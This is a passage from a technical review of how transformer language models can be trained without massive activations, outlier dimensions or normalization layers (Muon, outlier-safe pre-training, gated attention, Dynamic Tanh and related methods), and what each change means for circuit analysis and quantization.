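Fine-tuning can remove normalization from GPT-2, but massive activations make this much harder in models like LLaMA2-7B. A developer can instead try to train a model that never develops massive activations. The model still uses normalization, and the normalization scale still varies with the input, but no single coordinate or token dominates that scale.

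Most research on training models without outlier dimensions aims to improve low-precision arithmetic rather than interpretability. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. If these are spaced evenly from −1,000 to 1,000 to make room for one massive activation, they lie about 133 apart, and ordinary activations of 1 and 5 both round to 67. Outliers can cause worse problems during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that spikes from gated feed-forward layers often exceed the range of the 4-bit format, which causes overflow and makes training diverge.

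### Muon in place of Adam

Adam gives every weight its own step size, which ties its updates to the axes. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. With G as the gradient of a matrix W, β as a constant that controls how fast old gradients fade, and η as the learning rate, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, give the update as

M ← βM + G

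O ≈ (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M

W ← W − ηO

The second line replaces M with a matrix O whose singular values are all about 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix scales its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If M scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, O scales both by about 1, so Muon takes steps of about the same size in both.

These directions come from M, so they rotate with it. Singh showed that a rule must have this form to keep the rotational symmetry. The rule also keeps the symmetry when the rotation multiplies M from the left, as it does for matrices that write to the residual stream. In the earlier example with the gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step went along (1, 1), while Muon's goes along (0.95, 0.32), the direction of the gradient. Muon's step would still follow the gradient if the basis were rotated.

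Qu and colleagues show how this affects the weights in a small regression problem, where a matrix W has to turn a fixed input x into a fixed output y. They use the sign of the gradient as a simple stand-in for Adam. Starting from zero, the two rules converge to different solutions:

W = y sign(x)ᵀ / (|x₁| + |x₂| + …) for the sign rule

W = y xᵀ / ‖x‖² for Muon

If x is (3, 1) and y is 10, the sign rule gives the weights (2.5, 2.5) and Muon gives (3, 1). Both produce the right output. The sign rule finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, and that solution changes if the axes rotate. Muon finds the solution whose largest singular value is as small as possible, which limits how much the matrix can amplify any input.

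Training with Muon does not seem to reduce model quality. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) tuned several optimizers separately for each model and found that Muon did best at nearly all sizes in full precision. Developers have used Muon for models with up to a trillion parameters, including Kimi K2. But implementations typically use Adam for embeddings and biases, and the gains in normalization layers scale each coordinate separately whichever optimizer is used. A model trained with Muon may therefore still have outliers.

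### Outlier-safe pre-training

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using Muon and two changes to the architecture. They gave RMSNorm a single gain for all coordinates, so that normalization can't enlarge particular coordinates. They also multiplied the embeddings by a learnable matrix, which can be merged into the embedding matrix after training.

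Park and colleagues report an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model, so by this test the activations show no sign of a privileged basis. If the average includes the first token, an average this low also rules out large massive activations, because one token in 1,024 with a value of 1,000, as in the earlier example, would raise it by about 1.2. The three changes together lengthened training by 2 percent. After rounding to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam.

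The headline comparison doesn't show which change matters most, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out. The project's repository page, *Outlier Safe Pre Training* (2025), partly addresses this with smaller experiments on 100 billion tokens. One of these models used Muon for all parameters, including the embeddings, but kept the ordinary gains and had no embedding projection. The table also includes results with a fixed rotation that spreads large values over many coordinates before rounding.

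| Training | Excess kurtosis | 4-bit score | 4-bit score, rotated | 4-bit perplexity | 4-bit perplexity, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Muon only | 361.35 | 26.3 | 33.1 | 800,000 | 24.8 |

Muon alone reduced the excess kurtosis by a factor of five, but the model still had many outliers. Without the rotation, it was as unusable in 4 bits as the Adam model, but it worked with the rotation, so the remaining outliers were small enough for the rotation to spread out. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues, whose OrthoAdam removed most of the kurtosis only in models whose normalization layers had a single gain. In both cases, changing the optimizer was not enough while the normalization layers could still scale each axis separately.

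Park and colleagues conclude that outliers result from training choices and are not inherent to language models. Their model is a good counterexample to the idea that every large language model must have them, but it has 1.4 billion parameters, and the extreme cases in earlier sections come from models with 7 billion or more.

### Normalizing what a layer writes

Developers can also prevent massive activations while keeping Adam. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tests several placements of normalization in Llama-like models with 7 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The standard pre-norm design normalizes only what a layer reads, so nothing limits the size of what it writes. Sandwich normalization adds an RMSNorm at the layer's output:

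x′ = x + RMSNorm(Layer(RMSNorm(x)))

With gains of 1 and 4,096 coordinates, the vector that each layer adds has a length of 64, so no layer can change a coordinate by more than 64. A value in the thousands would then take dozens of layers to build up. Learned gains above 1 can loosen this limit.

A variant keeps the output normalization but normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side. The last model in the table uses DynamicTanh, which replaces normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately.

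| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Output normalization added | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output normalization, with input normalization for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives cut the largest activation by at least a factor of seven, and none had a higher perplexity than the standard design. The differences in perplexity are small enough that another random seed might change the ranking. Attention sinks remained in every case. With DynamicTanh they became more common, and heads still attended to the first token, although it had no activation spike.

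The paper takes the result for the query-key variant as confirmation that models produce spikes mainly to influence queries and keys, but the experiment can't separate this explanation from another one. In this variant, the values and the feed-forward layers read the stream at its full size, so a coordinate of 2,600 would reach them as 2,600 instead of 55. Large activations that had been harmless would then be harmful, and training would tend to suppress them. They would also protect less against large gradients.

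OLMo 2 also normalizes what its layers write to the residual stream, and Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. This gives the study's finding some support, although the model also differs from Llama in other ways.

Output normalization makes circuit analysis harder. A model with 32 pre-norm blocks normalizes each token's vector 65 times, and one with sandwich normalization does so 129 times. Each additional layer has a scale that depends on the input, and the heads of an attention layer no longer add their outputs to the residual stream independently. Reblitz-Richardson's attributions for OLMo-3-7B were too large by a factor of three because he had overlooked the output normalization layers.

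The table is also incomplete because the largest activation shows whether a model has massive activations at a few tokens, but not whether some coordinates are moderately large at every token. The kurtosis at ordinary tokens would show the latter.

### Gated attention

None of the changes to normalization removed the sink, because heads still needed a way to switch off. Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, provides one directly by multiplying a head's output by a number computed from the token's current vector h. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares gates that depend on h with gates set to a learned constant. It also varies how much of the attention output each gate controls, from one coordinate to the whole layer.

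| Gate | Controls | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Depends on h | One coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Depends on h | One head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Depends on h | All heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Constant | One coordinate | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Constant | One head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Constant | All heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |

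To make attention sinks unnecessary, a gate has to respond to the context and act on each head separately. A single gate for all heads turns them down together, so a head that should be off while others are on still has to attend to the first token. Gates that depended only on the token's position or its embedding also failed, with sink rates of 41.1 and 31.1 percent respectively, because whether a head should be off depends on the context and neither input reflects it.

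With a single responsive gate for all heads, the largest activation fell to 316, but almost a third of the heads kept a sink. This again shows that spikes can shrink without sinks disappearing. Constant gates halved the largest activation but barely affected the sinks, and the paper does not explain why.

Gates can themselves produce outliers. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* traced the most extreme values in a gated form of linear attention to the gating mechanism, which used a steep exponential function. That is a different kind of attention, but the finding suggests checking the gate's activations as well as the residual stream.

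### Explicit biases and learnable sinks

Instead of a gate, a developer can give each head something other than the first token to attend to. Su and colleagues list this approach, along with gates and modified versions of softmax, among the main strategies against sinks. The simplest version adds one learned score b to each head's softmax. If s_j is the head's score for token j, the attention to that token is

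exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Softmax-1, which Kaul and colleagues used, is the special case b = 0. The learned score has no value vector, so the attention it receives adds nothing to the output. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have a learned score of this kind in every head.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tested the learned score in a 10-billion-parameter pilot for a MiniMax model. In some heads, the score absorbed most of the attention that would have gone to a sink. In others it received little, and the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity on tasks for AI agents did not consistently improve, so they left the score out of the final design.

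This result conflicts with the finding of Sun and colleagues that explicit bias parameters prevent massive activations. But the two experiments measured different things. Lai and colleagues looked at attention and perplexity, and an attention sink can persist without massive activations. The mechanisms also differ. The learned score b is the same for every token, so a head can switch off only by pushing all its real scores below b. The head's score for the first token can vary with the query, which may make it easier for the head to learn to switch off.

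To save computation, each group of heads in the MiniMax model reads only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, which the model selects for each query. Lai and colleagues at first forced the model to include the first block. After they dropped this rule, the model kept selecting that block and heads still gave the first token much of their attention, so the sink persisted. These heads still distribute all their attention over the selected tokens, unlike those in the sparse GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues, whose sink largely disappeared. Sinks therefore seem to weaken because heads can attend to nothing, rather than because attention is sparse.

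### Spectral decay for models that already have outliers

All of these methods require training from scratch. Fine-tuning an Adam-trained model with Muon does not work well. Qu and colleagues trained two models with 561 million parameters, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each model with both optimizers. Each model had lower perplexity when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to train it. LLaMA2-7B, which was trained with Adam, scored 57.4 percent on a test of math word problems after fine-tuning on mathematics with Muon, compared with 61.7 percent after fine-tuning with Adam. Restricting fine-tuning to small, low-rank changes closed most of the gap, but such changes leave most of the original weights, and presumably their outliers, in place.

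Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, designed a penalty for this situation. They start from the fact that a matrix can lengthen a vector by at most its largest singular value σ₁. A layer with a moderate input therefore needs a large σ₁ to produce a huge output. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same fraction. Selective spectral decay adds the penalty

(λ/3) · (σ₁³ + σ₂³ + …)

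whose pull on a singular value σ is λσ², compared with λσ for weight decay. For σ = 1 the pull is λ in both cases, but for σ = 10 it is 100λ instead of 10λ.

Chavan and colleagues do not penalize most layers. For the largest activation in each layer, they compute the share of its magnitude that comes from the top singular components. They apply the penalty only if three or fewer components supply 95 percent of that magnitude, and only to those components. To save time, they decompose the matrices only once every 100 steps.

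They tested it mainly on SigLIP2, an image model from Google. In one feed-forward layer, the largest activation after fine-tuning was 615 with the penalty and 1,166 without it. In another, it was 60 instead of 176. At full precision, accuracy on the ImageNet classification test was 85.0 percent with or without the penalty. At 5-bit precision, with one of the rounding methods, accuracy was 78.0 percent with the penalty and 46.0 percent without it. Fine-tuning with Muon had little effect on the outliers.

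An activation of 615 is still an outlier. More importantly for circuit analysis, these measurements are of values inside feed-forward layers, before the layers write to the residual stream. Large values there can produce large coordinates in the stream, but the experiments do not show how much the stream changed.

Chavan and colleagues also argue that outliers grow with the amount of pre-training, because they are smallest in CLIP, larger in SigLIP and largest in SigLIP2. The three models share an architecture, but their training also differs in other respects, such as the loss function. Longer training does not always make outliers worse. In the language models of *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, increasing the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848. McClendon and colleagues found that massive activations rise to a peak during training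 and then decline.

### Whether outliers help training

If a model trains just as well without outliers, developers lose nothing by preventing them. Outliers have two proposed benefits. Chen and colleagues argue that a long first-token vector keeps large gradients from disturbing earlier layers, and their V-scale experiments support this. The second benefit, outlier-driven rescaling, was proposed in 2026 and concerns the forward pass. Normalization divides the whole vector by a scale that one large coordinate can dominate, so a model can make all the other coordinates larger or smaller by changing that one.

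Suppose 999 coordinates have a size of 1 and the last one is 20 at one token and 40 at another. Normalization divides the first vector by 1.18 and the second by 1.61, so the ordinary coordinates reach the next layer at 85 percent of their size at the first token and 62 percent at the second. A layer can thus weaken everything else the next layer reads by about a quarter by changing one coordinate. Without a large coordinate, it would have to write a long vector to have the same effect.

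*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports training runs in which the size of activation spikes did not consistently correlate with model quality. Raising the learning rate fourfold from the lowest setting improved perplexity from 11.8 to 10.1 and increased the largest activation from 1,447 to 3,818. But training on twice as much data improved perplexity further, to 9.5, while the largest activation halved. Turning off weight decay tripled the largest activation and made perplexity slightly worse. The sink rate followed quality more closely and reached 63.3 percent in the best of these models.

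Interventions are better evidence than correlations. Output normalization, responsive gates and DynamicTanh each removed most of the spike. Perplexity stayed at or below the baseline of 10.1 in all of these models except the one with a single gate for all heads, where it was 10.2. The paper concludes that either phenomenon can be suppressed without measurable damage. Tests on already trained models are harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that eliminating the massive activations that residual connections carry forward had no measurable effect on accuracy, whereas zeroing them ruined LLaMA2-7B's performance in the experiments described earlier. The results of such tests depend heavily on what replaces the outlier, and they show what a trained model relies on, which can differ from what helped it learn.

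The two positions are closer than they appear, because most of the successful interventions remove the outlier but also provide something that could serve the same function. A gate rescales a head's output explicitly. Output normalization gives each layer a learned gain and limits how much one layer can disrupt the residual stream. These models can therefore still rescale if rescaling is useful. The evidence supports the view that models don't need outliers, but not the stronger claim that outliers serve no purpose. A clean test would suppress the large coordinates without providing a substitute, then compare how stably models train at several learning rates. Outlier-safe pre-training comes closest to this test, since neither Muon nor a single gain is an obvious replacement for rescaling, and it worked at 1.4 billion parameters.

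### What this offers interpretability

No published study seems to have compared outlier-free models with ordinary ones on measures that matter to circuit analysis, such as attribution error, circuit size, or the quality of learned feature dictionaries. The benefit has to be inferred from how the methods work, and the inference is stronger for some methods than for others.

Analyses that average over tokens or measure distances should benefit most. If the first token's vector is about as long as the others, it no longer dominates a sentence average or the training loss of a sparse autoencoder. Cosine similarities and principal components reflect many coordinates instead of one. Adding a steering vector to every token changes each token's vector by a similar proportion. These benefits follow almost directly from the arithmetic in earlier sections, and any method that removes both massive activations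 and outlier dimensions should produce them.

Training a model without outlier dimensions should do little to improve direct logit attribution. The method's error comes from the final normalization scale, which still changes whenever a component is removed. In LLaMA2-7B, late layers cancel the massive activations before the final normalization, so preventing those activations would hardly alter the scale. Confidence neurons and self-repair through the scale can also persist, because they depend on normalization but not on outliers. Removing these effects requires a model whose normalization scales do not depend on the input.

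Attention patterns become easier to read only if the attention sink is removed too. Of the interventions here, only responsive gates removed it in the 7-billion-parameter models. The gate's value also shows directly how active a head is at each token, which an analyst otherwise has to estimate from the attention on the first token. But the gate is one more factor that depends on the input, so attribution methods would have to freeze it, as they freeze the normalization scale, and would then miss whatever caused the gate to open.

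Removing the privileged basis could also have a small downside. De Varda and colleagues raise the possibility that Adam is what makes the original axes slightly more meaningful. If so, training with Muon and a single gain might remove this slight advantage along with the outliers.

The closest thing to direct evidence is the sparse GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues. Its circuits needed fewer heads, and its sink was confined to the early layers. But their training also penalized every open connection, which would shrink circuits with or without a sink.

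A proper comparison would take few resources, because the project page for outlier-safe pre-training already lists 1.4-billion-parameter models that differ in one ingredient at a time, including the two in the table above. A researcher could measure how far direct logit attribution differs from the real effect of removing a head, as Baroni and colleagues did in GPT-2, and repeat this at an earlier normalization layer, where outliers should matter more. Training sparse autoencoders of the same size on each model, with and without the first token, would show whether the features improve or only the loss does. The comparison would need to control for overall model quality, because a better model may have different circuits for reasons unrelated to outliers.

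## Training transformers without normalization layers

A more radical option than preventing outliers is to train a model without normalization layers. Most recent attempts replace each normalization layer with a pointwise function, which transforms each coordinate independently of the others. Some of these models come close to ordinary language models in quality, but they have a nonlinearity at every coordinate of the residual stream instead of a scale shared by all coordinates.

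### Why training seemed to need normalization

Normalization limits how fast the residual stream grows with depth. Suppose each layer's output has the same variance as its input and is uncorrelated with it. Without normalization, the stream's variance doubles at every layer, so after 64 layers a typical coordinate is about 4 billion times its original size. If normalization rescales each layer's input to a variance of 1, each layer adds only 1 to the stream's variance. A stream that starts with a variance of 1 then has a variance of 65 after 64 layers, and a typical coordinate is about 8 times its original size.

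Earlier methods controlled this growth by scaling down each layer's output. Fixup (2019) gives the layers smaller initial weights, and SkipInit (2020) multiplies each layer's output by a learned number that starts small. If that number is 1/8 in the example, the variance grows by a factor of only 2.7 over all 64 layers. But neither method keeps the outputs small later in training. σReparam (2023) instead limits the largest singular value of the weight matrices throughout training. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) compared these methods on ViT-B, an image classifier. ViT-B reached 82.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet with LayerNorm, 82.5 with σReparam, 77.2 with Fixup and 74.1 with SkipInit. Fixup and SkipInit also needed much lower learning rates to keep training from diverging.

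### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu and colleagues proposed replacing every normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The vectors γ and β are the same gains and offsets as in LayerNorm, and α is one learned number per layer. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at −1 and 1. With α = 0.5, inputs of 0.2, 1, 5 and 50 become 0.10, 0.46, 0.99 and 1.00.

The idea came from plotting the inputs of LayerNorm layers against their outputs in three trained models for images and speech. The points for a single token lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all of the token's coordinates by the same number, their standard deviation. Tokens with a larger standard deviation have flatter lines. In the deeper layers, the lines of all tokens together form an S-shaped curve like tanh. About 99 percent of the points lie on its nearly straight middle part, and the bends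 come from a few coordinates with extreme values, beyond ±50 in the image classifier. Zhu and colleagues suspect that normalization is important because it squashes these outliers.

*SeeDNorm* (2025) connects the two functions through the derivative of RMSNorm. With y = xᵢ/s as one normalized coordinate, the derivative of y with respect to its own input is (1/s)(1 − y²/d). The other entries of the derivative describe how the remaining coordinates act on y through the scale. If we ignore those entries and treat s as a constant c, we get an equation with a simple solution:

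dy/dx = (1/c)(1 − y²/d), so y = √d · tanh(x / (c√d))

RMSNorm thus reduces to DyT when all vectors have the same length and the coordinates no longer affect one another. The formula implies that α should shrink as 1/√d, where d is the model width. Wider models needed a smaller α, but when the width doubled from 4,096 to 8,192, the best starting value fell by a factor of four rather than the predicted 1.4.

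Training starts with γ = 1, β = 0 and, in most models, α = 0.5. For language models, Zhu and colleagues chose the starting value of α by training each model on 30 billion tokens with different settings. The best values for LLaMA 7B were 0.8 before attention layers and 0.2 elsewhere. For LLaMA 70B, they were 0.2 and 0.05. Zhu and colleagues also had to multiply the language models' embeddings by a learned number that starts at √d, because the activations were otherwise too small for training to progress.

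During training, α stays close to the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's input, so on average it rescales the input about as much as normalization would. It can't adjust to individual tokens, so tanh has to handle the extreme values. When Zhu and colleagues kept α and removed tanh, two image classifiers reached about 60 percent accuracy and then diverged.

### Dynamic erf

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, studied which properties a pointwise function needs to replace normalization. They trained ViT-B with many variants and concluded that the function should be centred on zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and either always increasing or always decreasing. Bounds helped but were not strictly necessary. A model using a function that grows like ln(x² + 1) still trained, while one using a function that grows like x^(2/3) diverged.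 A straight line cut off at ±1 reached 82.2 percent accuracy, almost the same as LayerNorm.

Among the functions with these properties, the error function scored best, and Chen and colleagues built Dynamic erf (Derf) from it:

Derf(x) = γ ⊙ erf(αx + s) + β, with erf(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᶻ e^(−t²) dt

It has the same S shape as tanh but approaches its limits faster. The shift s is one learned number per layer and starts at 0. The other parameters start at the same values as in DyT. The table compares the three designs on models for images, speech, DNA and text.

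| Model | Measure | Normalization | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, images | Accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L, images | Accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, image generation | FID (lower is better) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, speech | Loss | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| Caduceus, DNA | Accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, text | Loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

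The gain for ViT-B is partly due to selection, because Chen and colleagues chose the error function for its score on that model and on two smaller image generators. The gains for ViT-L, DiT-XL, and the speech and DNA models are better evidence because the search did not use them. Derf only matches LayerNorm on text.

Every model tested fit its training data less well with either pointwise function than with normalization. For GPT-2, the training loss was 2.948 with LayerNorm, 2.970 with Derf and 2.982 with DyT. Chen and colleagues infer that pointwise functions act as regularizers, since a function that can't adapt to each token makes overfitting harder. If so, large language models have little to gain from this regularization, because they see most of their training text only once or a few times and overfit much less.

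### Whether language models keep their performance

Independent researchers have tested DyT on language models at smaller scales. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares DyT with RMSNorm and its own alternative in Llama-style models trained on web text. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026) tests DyT in GPT-2-style models trained on subsets of Wikipedia text. The table compares losses within each row. Zhu and colleagues report training losses, and the other losses are from held-out text.

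| Test | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Loss with normalization | Loss with DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | 64 million | 1.8 | 3.631 | 4.313 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374 million | 20 | 3.216 | 3.299 |
| Byun and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 | 2.877 | 2.894 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 29 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 13 billion | 15 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 34 billion | 6 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
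| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The LLaMA models of Zhu and colleagues also had the same average score with DyT as with RMSNorm on 15 multiple-choice and question-answering tasks, for example 0.549 at 70 billion parameters. This is the largest test, but all four models trained on 200 billion tokens. A common rule for efficient training calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 1.4 trillion for the largest model. The 7-billion-parameter model would need only 140 billion, so it is the best evidence about fully trained models. The DynamicTanh model from the previous section, also with 7 billion parameters, matched its RMSNorm counterpart in perplexity too, although more of its heads had attention sinks.

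Byun and colleagues found that DyT raised perplexity by 9 percent at 374 million parameters and only slightly at 1 billion. They chose each method's settings on the larger model and used them for both sizes, which may have hurt DyT at the smaller size, since the best α depends on width. They trained each model only once, so the difference of 0.017 at 1 billion parameters could be due to chance. After brief instruction fine-tuning, the larger DyT model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the RMSNorm model (24.6 compared with 26.0) but slightly lower accuracy on downstream tasks. They also report that activations grow with depth in the DyT model. Tanh bounds each layer's input, but the residual stream still accumulates the layers' outputs.

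Verma's results are the least favorable to DyT. With 118 million tokens of text, DyT raised the loss by 10 to 28 percent compared with normalization, in models from 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters. With only 1 million tokens, which the models saw about 160 times, it lowered the smallest model's loss by 27 percent, from 9.4 to 6.8. That supports the idea that DyT works as a regularizer, although both versions were nearly useless (guessing uniformly gives a loss of 10.8). DyT did worse on the larger dataset partly because it learned more slowly. In models with a modified form of attention, doubling the number of training steps shrank the gap between DyT and normalization from about 0.89 to 0.46. Raising α also reduced DyT's deficit.

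Two of Verma's six Llama-style runs with DyT never improved on their initial loss of about 7.4. When he replaced the gated feed-forward layers with a version based on a different nonlinearity, all three runs trained. He suspects that multiplying two projections in a gated layer produces large values that push DyT into its flat range. Gated layers don't always cause this failure. The LLaMA models of Zhu and colleagues also have them and trained stably at up to 70 billion parameters, with tuned values of α and the extra embedding multiplier. Verma worked alone with very small training budgets, so his results are better evidence of how easily DyT fails with other settings than of its limits.

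None of these studies reports a frontier-scale model with a pointwise function in place of normalization, and Byun and colleagues still call normalization before each layer the de facto choice for large language models. Leading developers often keep their architectures private, so some may use it. The main incentive would be speed, but replacing RMSNorm cut the training time of LLaMA 7B by about 8 percent in a short benchmark, a modest gain for a less tested design.

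Byun and colleagues' alternative had a lower loss than RMSNorm at both sizes (3.207 and 2.802). It computes γ ⊙ tanh(λx / (κs)), where λ and κ are constants and s is the root mean square of the token's vector. This combines an input-dependent scale with a tanh, which makes it worse for circuit analysis than either alone.

### Attribution through a pointwise function

DyT removes the coupling between coordinates that makes normalization awkward. In the two-number example from the first section, the stream was (3, 4). With α = 0.5, the next layer receives (0.905, 0.964). Deleting the component that wrote (3, 0) leaves (0, 0.964). The second coordinate stays the same, whereas RMSNorm raised it from 1.13 to 1.41. A neuron therefore can't lower the model's confidence by lengthening the stream, and removing a head doesn't rescale everything else. A massive activation of 2,600 becomes 1 and leaves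 the token's other coordinates at their usual size.

However, contributions to the same coordinate don't add linearly. Suppose two components each write 1 to one coordinate. Together they produce tanh(1) = 0.762, and either one alone produces 0.462. Removing either component lowers the output by 0.30, but removing both lowers it by 0.76. Such overlap is normal because attention heads and feed-forward layers write to nearly all coordinates.

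An analyst can still split a logit exactly by freezing one factor per coordinate. With r as the final stream, c as a component's output and w as the unembedding vector with γ folded in, the attribution is

w₁c₁ · tanh(αr₁)/r₁ + w₂c₂ · tanh(αr₂)/r₂ + …

The attributions of all components add up to the logit, apart from the offset, as they do with a frozen normalization scale. But there are now d frozen numbers instead of one, and each changes when the analyst removes a component.

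The size of the error depends on how many coordinates lie in the flat part of the curve. Verma counted a coordinate as saturated if αx was above 2 or below −2, where the slope is about 7 percent of its maximum or less. In his 64-million-parameter model, 23 percent of activations were saturated after training on 118 million tokens, and 49 percent after training on 1 million. If a component supplies a third of the value of a coordinate with αx = 3, removing it lowers the tanh output only from 0.995 to 0.964. The component therefore appears to matter little, much as self-repair hides a head's contribution. Gradient-based estimates also fail in this region, because DyT's slope is close to zero along every saturated coordinate, whereas the derivative of RMSNorm is zero only along the stream vector. DyT could therefore make attribution patching less accurate than normalization does, but this is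 inferred from the formula, and nobody seems to have measured it.

A linear function clipped at both ends would be easier to analyze than tanh or erf. It is exactly linear between the cut-offs, so the analyst has to treat only the saturated coordinates separately. It performed almost as well as LayerNorm in image classifiers, but in Verma's small language models it showed the same pattern of gains and losses as DyT.

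### A privileged basis by construction

The first section's argument that no coordinate should matter relied on rotating the stream without changing the model's output. DyT's gains and offsets can be folded into the weights as before, but its tanh remains and makes such a rotation impossible. Suppose a feature has size 4 and α = 0.5. If the feature lies along one axis, the stream is (4, 0), and the next layer receives a vector of length 0.96. If it lies at 45 degrees, the stream is (2.83, 2.83), and the next layer receives (0.89, 0.89), which has length 1.26. The change in direction alone makes the feature 30 percent stronger.

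A privileged basis could help an analyst, because individual coordinates might come to represent particular properties, as some neurons do. Whether this happens during training is an open question. If features remain spread over many coordinates, they still affect one another even though tanh is applied to each coordinate separately, because each coordinate carries parts of several features.

### Interactions between features

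Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, used DyT to measure how features in one layer influence features in the next. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the stream before a feed-forward block and another on the stream after it. The derivative of each later feature with respect to each earlier one is then an entry of the matrix

E · (I + W₂ Φ W₁ D) · U

Here U contains the directions of the active earlier features, E contains the directions that detect the active later ones, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the feed-forward layer. The diagonal matrices Φ and D contain the slopes of the neurons and of DyT, and the identity I represents the path that skips the layer. With ten active features on each side, the result is a ten-by-ten table for each token, small enough to compute at every training step. Fillingham and colleagues could therefore penalize its entries to encourage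 fewer connections.

They considered the same calculation intractable with LayerNorm, whose derivative is a full d × d matrix for every token. For a 1,024-token text in GPT-2 Small, storing these matrices takes about 2.4 gigabytes by their formula (they list 768 megabytes), compared with 3 megabytes for DyT. But an analyst doesn't need to store them. The derivative of RMSNorm is a multiple of the identity minus a single column times a single row, so with the gains folded into W₁, its product with the neighbouring matrices is

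(1/s) · (W₁U − (W₁x)(xᵀU) / ‖x‖²)

This takes only a few extra vector products. LayerNorm works the same way once its mean subtraction is included in W₁. The diagonal derivative is therefore convenient but not essential for this purpose.

The experiment used a tiny model, with four layers and 216,000 parameters, that learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare's plays. The researchers had replaced its LayerNorm with DyT by fine-tuning. Autoencoders trained with the penalty needed 8.5 percent fewer connections overall but did worse in the first and last layers. These scores cover only the feed-forward layers, without the DyT in front of them, so they don't show how well the method works across a pointwise function.

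### Small models with no normalization at all

A model with neither normalization nor a pointwise substitute reads the residual stream linearly, so the equations of Elhage and colleagues, which omit normalization, hold exactly. Direct logit attribution matches the direct effect of removing a component, and rotating the residual stream does not change the model's output if the weights that read from and write to it are rotated to match.

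Kanavalau and colleagues came close to training such models from scratch, but they started with normalization in place and faded it out with the gate they also used on GPT-2. They trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and texts of up to 512 tokens. When they kept only the final normalization, the training loss was almost the same throughout as in the ordinary model. Removing that layer too required the fixed-target auxiliary loss described earlier, so the models with no normalization left still had an added constraint.

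*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that removing the final normalization can destabilize larger-scale training. It tested looped language models, which run a text through the same layers several times, and kept the normalization inside the layers. In one pre-norm design, removing the final normalization raised the loss from 2.03 to 2.11 after 19,000 steps. It also caused 11 sudden jumps in loss within 25,000 steps, while the normalized model had none, and the largest gradient rose from 16 to 52 million. A final normalization with no learned scale was enough to prevent the jumps.

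Small models without normalization lack most of what makes language models interesting to study. A model trained on children's stories has no circuits for code, factual knowledge or long documents, and its vocabulary leaves out much of ordinary text. Like the LN-free GPT-2 XL, it can also fail badly on unusual inputs. Its layers read the residual stream exactly linearly, but attention and the feed-forward nonlinearity still complicate the analysis. Any circuit found in the small model also needs a separate test in a model that people use.
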